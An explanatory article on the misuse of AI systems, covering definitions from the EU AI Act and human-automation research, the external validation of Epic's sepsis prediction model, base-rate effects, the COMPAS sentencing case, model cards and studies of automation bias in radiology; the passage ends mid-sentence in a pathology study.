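# Misuse of AI systems: use outside a system's purpose or beyond its proven limits

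## What counts as misuse

Misuse of an AI system means using it for a purpose its maker did not intend, or relying on it further than the evidence supports. This can happen even when the system works as promised. Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, so that the radiologist reads the worst ones first. One night, when no radiologist is on duty, a junior doctor sees a patient's X-ray at the bottom of the queue, concludes that the lungs are clear, and sends the patient home with pneumonia. The software ranked the X-ray correctly, since every other one that night was more urgent, but the doctor treated the reading order as a diagnosis.

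Nobody in this story meant any harm, but misuse also covers deliberate acts, such as using AI systems for fraud or spying. Researchers who study how people work with machines mostly use the word for errors like the doctor's, while people who work on AI safety mostly use it for deliberate harm. The choice of definition affects both how much misuse there appears to be and what might prevent it.

### What a system is for

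The most exact vocabulary comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. In the invented case, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The doctor is a user, meaning someone who operates the system or acts on its output. Article 3 does not define users separately. Someone who asks a chatbot at home about a rash is a user but not a deployer.

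The intended purpose of an AI system is the use the provider has in mind for it, including the context and conditions of that use. The instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's promotional and sales statements establish this purpose. A company that describes its product as a sorting tool in the manual but advertises it as able to detect pneumonia has therefore arguably widened the product's intended purpose.

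Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems. The doctor's error seems a fair example, since it is easy to foresee that a tired person will treat a ranking as a verdict. Several of the provider's legal duties depend on these two definitions. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 left both unchanged, as the consolidated text in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

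Both definitions measure use against purpose alone, so they miss use beyond a system's proven limits. Those limits are the tasks, people and conditions for which there is evidence that the system performs well enough. Suppose the radiologist is on duty after all and uses the software just as the manual describes, but on images from a portable scanner on which nobody ever tested it. This use is within the system's purpose but beyond its proven limits. The two need not match, because a provider can state a purpose without doing the testing needed to establish limits. If a provider advertises a purpose that no evidence supports, a user can follow every instruction and still rely on the system too much, and it would be strange to blame the user for that.

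### Overreliance, neglect and abuse

The study of misuse predates current AI. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people work with automated machinery and distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse means that people rely on automation too much, which leads them to monitor it poorly or biases their decisions. Disuse means that people neglect or underuse automation. Abuse means that designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who must work with it.

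Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, partly because even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. For example, a system might catch 99% of real faults and wrongly sound on 1% of healthy readings. If only 100 readings in 100,000 come from a real fault, the system catches 99 of them but also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 healthy readings, so roughly ten in every eleven alarms are false. Operators who learn this will start to ignore the alarm or switch it off, even when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who choose a trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is. An operator who seems stubborn may therefore be responding to how the alarm was set.

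Abuse has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It is something designers and managers do, and they can do it without ill will. The human job typically becomes a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. If the hospital in the invented case had bought the sorting software and then cut the night radiologist's job to pay for it, that would be abuse, and the doctor's misuse would follow naturally. Parasuraman and Riley say more generally that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

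Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines misuse somewhat more sharply, as what goes wrong when people rely on automation where they shouldn't and, without meaning to, break an assumption that is critical to its working. One of their cases is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of the opposite failure is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See also warn that treating reliance as either on or off is a simplification, because it is usually a matter of degree.

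More recent writing tends to use the terms overreliance, for accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, for rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. None of these categories depends on malice, so under the 1997 definitions a fraudster who skillfully clones a voice is using the automation rather than misusing it.

### Misuse as malice

In AI safety, by contrast, the emphasis is mostly on intentional harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how researchers at Google DeepMind think about severe harm from advanced AI, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure. The paper distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer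 did not intend; from mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it; and from structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues draw these lines largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the defences differ. That is sensible for their purpose, but the doctor with the X-rays is hard to place, because the doctor had no bad intent, the software's output was correct, and a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented the harm. This gap is not an error, since they say their areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and they cover only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly.

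Policy reports follow a similar pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, is behaviour that Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, but the report discusses it under systemic risks, along with effects on the labour market. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) names "Misuse and Criminal Risks" as one of five risk areas, which suggests that its contributors were thinking of malicious use.

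In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco. They argue that debate about openly released models has concentrated on malicious builders and users, and has often overlooked casual abuse, inappropriate deployment and the actions of well-meaning developers, which they think account for many of the most pressing risks. By inappropriate deployment they mean deploying a system that is immature, or whose shortcomings affect people because someone misunderstood or miscommunicated how it behaves. They hold the builder and the user jointly responsible.

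Both senses of misuse matter in practice. Defences against malice try to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. They would not have helped the patient with pneumonia, because the hospital had bought the software for doctors like the one treating that patient.

### Putting the two senses together

Most of these cases can be classified by asking whether the use went outside the system's purpose or beyond its proven limits, and whether the person knew that it did. Misuse is called "deliberate" here if the person knew, whether or not they wished anyone harm.

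| | Deliberate | Inadvertent |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the intended purpose** | Fraudsters use AI to make deepfake adverts for a scam | A doctor reads an urgency ranking as a diagnosis (the invented case) |
| **Beyond the proven limits** | A military body uses a general-purpose model for surveillance and targeting before anyone has shown that it is fit for this | A lawyer files court papers with citations that a chatbot made up |

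*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of recorded AI incidents, includes both the scam adverts and the false citations. The military example comes from François and colleagues (2025), who wrote that the bodies using such models for intelligence and targeting had not yet shown that the models were developed rigorously enough to support claims that they were safe and fit for use. The officials might well dispute their place in that cell, and might say they have evidence they cannot publish.

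The line between the columns isn't sharp either. If a colleague corrects the doctor on Monday and the doctor does the same thing on Tuesday, the error has become deliberate. One event can also involve acts in different cells. If a manager knowingly leaves the night shift with an unsuitable tool and the doctor then misreads it, the manager's act belongs in the left column and the doctor's in the right. The manager's act roughly fits the 1997 sense of "abuse".

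General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, pose a larger difficulty. The AI Act describes such a model as capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks, and a system based on one as able to serve a variety of purposes. François and colleagues compare such a system to a hammer, which a person can wield as a weapon or drop on a foot. With a purpose that broad, the top row of the grid is reduced mainly to what the provider forbids in its terms of use. Those terms cover deliberate misuse such as fraud well enough, but it is quite hard to use a chatbot outside its purpose by accident.

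The bottom row, by contrast, is too broad to be of much use. Evidence of performance applies to particular tasks, and François and colleagues say that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering an intended use. Success at one task is also weak evidence of success at another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems that excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. On a strict reading, then, many everyday uses of a chatbot are beyond its proven limits, and almost everyone who has one is misusing it.

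Part of the difficulty goes away when a company builds the model into a product for one job, such as transcribing medical consultations, because the company then states a purpose that the product can be tested against. With a bare chatbot, people have to judge what the purpose is. Allmendinger and colleagues tell their coders to write down what the provider presents the system as being for, in its context of use, and then to judge the use that led to harm. The coders may not answer "unclear" just because no one has stated a purpose. This is probably the best one can do, though two careful people could apply it to the same conversation and disagree.

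### How much misuse is on record

Allmendinger and colleagues also provide the largest recent count. They merged three public databases and found 9,001 incidents, recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026, in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. They assigned each incident one main type of risk. Malicious actors and misuse account for 3,828 incidents, or 43%, while failures and limitations of the systems themselves account for 13%. A language model classified the incidents, and it agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

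The 43% mostly covers incidents in the left-hand column of the grid. Under the coding rules, an incident belongs in this category when a person deliberately used AI to do harm through propaganda or mass surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons, or fraud or the manipulation of particular victims (including sexual deepfakes). Overreliance has its own code in a different category. Because each incident gets only one main type, some inadvertent misuse is probably coded elsewhere too. For example, a case in which invented citations misled a lawyer could easily be coded as false information. The codebook has a separate field for misuse in the AI Act's sense, but the 43% does not come from it.

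The figure also depends heavily on which incidents are included. The databases rely on media coverage, and as Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge, they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. More than two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from a monitor that groups news reports. A deepfake of a politician is newsworthy, whereas a doctor who trusts a ranking too far may never learn of the mistake. When the researchers narrowed the sample to 1,901 incidents that they could match to companies with US securities filings before and after the event, the share for malicious actors and misuse fell to 8%, and the share for system failures rose to 30%. One reason is that 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents have no named provider or deployer. Deliberate misuse seems to be common, but these data are not enough to determine how common inadvertent misuse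 is.

### People, institutions or design

Much of the misuse of AI systems comes from how people behave. The same image generator can illustrate a school newsletter or a scam, depending entirely on who is using it and why. Criminals abuse tools and busy professionals trust them too much, so law, management and training are part of the answer.

The older research, however, gives some reason to doubt that misuse is mainly a problem of people and institutions, and design may matter too. Parasuraman and Riley list several factors that affect how well people monitor automation, including workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displays its own state. A manager controls the workload, but whoever built the system largely controls the other two, along with the claims in the sales brochure. The doctor's night might have gone differently if the X-ray software had shown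 low-ranked films in reassuring green, or if it had marked each of them "not yet read". The most telling evidence would come from cases where only the design changes and cases where only the training and rules change.

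## How a system's limits are established and how they are passed

Tests establish an AI system's proven limits. A test shows how well the system did one task, on one collection of cases, at one setting. People pass the limits when they assume the result holds more widely. This is easy to do because they often see only a single number, such as "90% accurate", without the task, cases and setting behind it.

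Several groups have tested a hospital warning system for sepsis and got very different results, which shows how much those choices matter. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose medical records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 minutes the model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score is high enough.

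### What a test result depends on

Someone first has to define the task, which is hard for sepsis because doctors have no single agreed definition. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who later evaluated Epic's model, objects in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. Good results on Epic's definition show that the model can predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, but not that it can find sepsis before they do, which is what a hospital wants from a warning.

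The developer then needs test data, meaning cases with known answers. Epic had records of more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Strictly, the results hold only for patients like those. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, use the term external validity for how far performance carries over from test conditions to other people and settings. They also point out that an average over all cases can hide large differences between groups.

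The answers a model is tested against can also be wrong. Many researchers now count a patient as septic only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If all the staff miss a case of sepsis, the patient is labeled as not septic, and the model is scored as correct if it raised no alert.

Next, someone chooses a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. A low threshold catches more ill patients but also produces more false alarms. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that when critics complained of false alarms in 2021, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. That is fair, but a higher threshold would also have made the model miss more cases. The test data can't show which error is worse, because that depends on how many staff are free to respond and how much harm a missed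 case does.

Researchers measure a diagnostic system's accuracy by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system doesn't flag. Both change with the threshold score for flagging a patient, so researchers often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a hospital has to run its alerts at one threshold and can't tell from the AUC how many mistakes to expect there.

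A model's measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that a newer version of Epic's model has an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every score counts separately. The share of alerts that were right drops from 14.5% to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Both sets of figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences over a shift.

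### When the patients or conditions change

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known outside test of the original model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's information sheet. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (about 7%). At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%).

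Only about 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what staff already knew. Of the patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Singh attributes the gap largely to differences in how Epic and his own team defined sepsis and its onset. His team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a system was built or tested and the data it receives in use, may also have contributed, since Michigan's patients may well have differed from Epic's.

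The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the university's researchers isolated the effect of timing. They took the model's scores for 77,000 hospitalised adults and changed only which scores they counted. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders that test already suspects sepsis, and the researchers think the model's scores partly reflected signs of this suspicion in the patient's record.

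Comparisons between hospitals provide better evidence of distribution shift itself. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This may be because very sick patients can look septic when they aren't.

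Conditions can also change within one hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, 24 US hospitals cancelled routine operations and their patient numbers fell by 35%, yet daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Nurses at Michigan Medicine found the volume untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts were presumably right, and the rise doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. But there were more alerts than the hospital had planned for.

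Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, it adopted a newer international definition of sepsis, which did not exist when the company built the original. Hospitals can also tune this version on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version also performed much better when compared with clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

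The four health systems changed only which model triggered the alerts, so the improvement in accuracy seems to be due to the redesign. However, the new model was already in use during the study, and its alerts may have prompted staff to order cultures and antibiotics. The researchers' definition of sepsis relied on those same orders, so the alerts could have made the model's predictions look more accurate than they were, although sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

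The new version still behaves differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed far more cases than it expected. The researchers advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, but note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them first.

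As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the original. Those that kept the original were using it for its intended purpose, but there is only weak evidence that it does the job well enough. A nurse who trusts one of its scores is in a sense relying on it too much, but the managers who bought it and the company that sold it are the ones who could have known better.

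### When the condition is rarer

A system can also pass its limits while its error rates stay exactly the same. Sensitivity and specificity start from people whose condition is known and ask what the system does with them. A doctor looking at an alert has the reverse problem and wants to know how likely it is that this patient is ill. The measure for this is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right. It depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested:

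Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 people. In one clinic 20% of the people have the condition, and in the other 2% do.

| | Base rate of 20% | Base rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positives | 180 | 18 |
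| False positives | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positives that are right | 69% | 16% |

This is the same effect that makes most alarms false when machine faults are rare. A doctor who moves from one clinic to the other and trusts the alerts as before will be wrong most of the time, even though the manual's figures are accurate in both places. (Negative results, on the other hand, become slightly more reliable: 97% are right in the first clinic and 99.8% in the second.)

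This limit is especially easy to miss if the developer tested the system on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, which is a convenient way to get enough ill people to study. With a base rate of 50%, 90% of the same system's positive results would be correct. The developer could accurately report that figure in a brochure and still badly mislead a clinic that wanted to screen the general public.

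Wong, Currey and colleagues' results show the effect in real hospitals. The second sepsis model had its best AUC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its specificity was 96%. At Oregon Health & Science University the AUC was 0.85 and the specificity 88%. Yet alerts were right more often in Oregon (26%) than in Cleveland (20%), because about 6% of the Oregon encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, compared with fewer than 2% in Cleveland. The nine-hospital study suggests that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, where they distinguish cases better. That may be true, but such hospitals will probably also see more false alarms for each true one.

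A system with a low predictive value can still be useful if the person acting on its result knows roughly how likely that result is to be right. A 16% chance of a dangerous illness is a good reason to do a blood test but a poor reason to operate. The same applies outside medicine, for instance to errors in searches of large face databases, where nearly everyone in the database is the wrong person.

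### When the question changes

Sometimes a system predicts what its maker trained it to predict, but its users need to know something else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for how much care the patient needed, since sick people's care generally costs more.

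Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software therefore gave them lower scores than their health warranted. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that closing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 18% to 47%.

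An ordinary accuracy test might not have caught this, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The error was treating predicted cost as a measure of need. In a trial with the manufacturer, the researchers changed the target to a mixture of cost and health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This is fairly strong evidence that design can matter more than training in such cases, because the clinicians needed no training.

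COMPAS scores the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The company Northpointe built it to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole, but a Wisconsin court used it in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge referred to the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

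Loomis appealed, partly because the company's trade secrets prevented him from checking how it had calculated the scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, finding that the judge had enough other reasons for it. The court ruled that judges could continue to consult COMPAS but could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that COMPAS relies on group data and so cannot identify which individuals will reoffend, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its maker did not develop it for sentencing.

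The warnings cover both kinds of limit, since COMPAS was used outside its intended purpose and without local evidence to support it. The change of purpose matters even if the scores are accurate, because a sentence depends partly on how serious the crime was and how much the offender is to blame, and a forecast of reoffending is not evidence of either. Under the court's compromise, judges may consider the score if they bear its weaknesses in mind, but they have no guidance on how much weight to give it, and "high risk" is hard to disregard after reading it.

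Both cases fit an entry in IBM's catalogue of AI risks. *Improper usage risk for AI* warns that people who reuse a model without understanding its original data, design intent and goals may get unexpected behaviour. The health-cost case shows that this can also happen on a model's first use, if the provider itself overlooks the difference between what the model predicts and what the customer wants.

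### Writing the limits down

Users can only respect limits they know about. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model. A model card describes the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, the data and measures used to test it, and the results for different groups and conditions. Instructions for use serve a similar purpose for a finished product. The AI Act calls for the systems it classes as high-risk to come with instructions that give the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks.

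One limit on Epic's second model is a good example of a clear record. The company advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a patient's visit unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. A hospital can follow this rule without knowing any statistics, and it can work out how many sepsis cases the rule affects. At Michigan, 30% of the encounters with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour and without a blood count, so the model could not reliably warn of them.

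The original model's information sheet was less helpful, even though Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was sound on its own terms. A buyer who read that the AUC was 0.76 to 0.83 could not have guessed how well the model would do on patients whom doctors did not yet suspect of having sepsis. A more useful description, based on the 2021 study, would be that among adult inpatients at one US academic hospital in 2018 and 2019, where 7% of stays involved sepsis, a threshold of 6 caught a third of the cases and one alert in eight was right. A hospital manager can compare each part of that description with conditions on the wards.

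Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, list model cards among the tools for responsible AI that organisations have found hard to put into practice. They cite earlier findings that these tools concentrate on technical staff, with users often an afterthought. They propose that outside assessors interview everyone involved, including users and the people affected, and examine both how the developer built the system and its results. They have tried this on two systems, a private firm's document tagger and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. These trials are encouraging but too few to show that the approach prevents misuse. A model card also cannot by itself stop someone from using the model for a task the card doesn't cover, so some organisations have processes for approving new uses.

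### When one model does many tasks

Limits are much harder to establish for general-purpose models. Epic could in principle list the conditions under which its sepsis model works, because the model does only one thing, but nobody can list every task that people will give to a chatbot. Success is also too uneven for a developer to test a sample of tasks and assume that the model does about as well on similar ones. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this unevenness "jaggedness".

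This unevenness also appears within a single line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work on their own, completed research tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October 2026, they did so in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both kinds of task are part of AI research, and the same people at the same company assigned them. A researcher who had learned to trust the agents with the first kind and then gave them the second would see the failure rate rise from about one in five to three in four.

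An overall score that averages the tasks a model does well with those it does badly would not accurately describe its performance on either. Morris and colleagues propose that developers measure and publish a "jaggedness profile" that shows where a model is strong and where it is weak. This would be more informative than an overall score, but it would still cover only the tasks that someone thought to test. People who use a model for something unusual would have to test it on that task themselves, in effect doing the provider's job.

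Limits can also become too strict. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, so the models may have improved somewhat less than these figures suggest. Still, a manager who banned agents from such tasks in March and never reviewed the ban would by October have been turning down help that was probably worth having, at least where the work was easy to check. This is underreliance, and it is a mistake even when the manager is following an official document.

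Frequent testing would help, but testing is becoming more difficult. Staff at METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Records of a system's limits need a version number and a date because results for one version may not apply to another. A hospital that rejected Epic's model because of the 2021 results made a sensible decision, but those results are no longer a good reason to reject the second version. The 2026 results are also no reason to trust the original. They don't show how well the new model works without local tuning either, because all four health systems first tuned it on their own patients.

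## Why people trust a system more than the evidence allows

A record of a system's limits only helps if the system's users act on it, and often they don't. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over evidence against it. This leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. The doctor who missed the pneumonia at the bottom of the X-ray queue made an omission error. Prescribing antibiotics to a healthy patient because the software ranked the patient as urgent would have been a commission error.

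Some trust is unavoidable, because nobody can fully understand every complex machine they use. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. It should also have good resolution, their term for how closely trust rises and falls with the automation's abilities. A nurse who trusts the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model equally shows poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right for one of them.

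### Wrong advice and missing alerts

The best-known experiment on commission errors is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

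| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestion was right. It helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group then got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

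These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that no real AI system produced the suggestions, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The gap between the columns also includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not of how often this happens at work.

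Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied omission errors with a commercial product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the software marking suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers that the software missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so using the software led them to miss cancers that they could often find alone. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in these cases when using the software (0.44 instead of 0.47). This change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so they may have judged what they saw differently as well as looked less.

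False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI but only two did so with it. The software had given its marks scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers. The researchers suggest that vendors focus on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss some false alarms.

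Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their test with the software's mistakes, so the test can't show whether AI makes screening better or worse overall. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, gives more direct evidence. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists can be misled by a system's errors and still do better with it overall, if it is right often enough.

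### When checking pays

Checking every output would defeat the purpose of most systems. A simple rule is to check when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of checking.

Suppose an error costs $10,000, and a $50 check catches every error. Skipping the check saves money on average only if the system is more than 99.5% reliable. At 99.9% reliability, an unchecked output loses $10 on average, so skipping the check is reasonable and saves $40 per case. If the same person keeps skipping checks in a new setting where the system is only 90% reliable, an unchecked output loses $1,000 on average, and the habit adds an expected loss of $950 per case.

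The habit of trusting the system was sensible where the person learned it. Different patients or a rarer condition can make the system less reliable without changing anything on the screen, so the person may have no reason to reconsider.

The rule also shows how much evidence it takes to justify not checking. A system that is 99% reliable falls short of the break-even point, yet it has a 37% chance of getting 100 outputs in a row right. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, a person would need about 600 checked outputs without an error. Someone who stops checking after a good first month no longer collects the evidence needed to tell whether stopping was justified.

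Checks miss some errors, so the cost of an error should be multiplied by the share of errors that the check catches. If an error costs $10,000, the system is 99% reliable, and a $50 check catches only 40% of errors, the check prevents an expected loss of $40 and isn't worth doing. The person who would do the check is also often not the person an error would harm. A radiologist who skips a check saves time, but the patient bears most of the harm if the system was wrong. Some overreliance may therefore be a reasonable response to a heavy workload and poor incentives, even though it doesn't help the patient.

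### Why people check too little

One reason is that checking takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure described as correct "according to the AI", and judged whether it really was. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures as wrong. The other half also had to enter the right figure, and they accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak, though the extra work was only typing in a number.

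Some checks fail because the person lacks the knowledge to do them. The workers caught 82% of errors that amounted to a misspelled number and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Promising a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because the bonus was too small or because the workers were already trying as hard as they could.

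Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helps more with some medical tasks than others. A doctor can check a marked region on a scan by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctor either repeats the work or accepts the answer unchecked. This is plausible, but the trials he reviews did not test it.

People also have limited attention and time. Older research mostly found automation bias in people doing several things at once, but it also occurs when people have only one task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model built to detect such cells. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially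 wrong on many of the others. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

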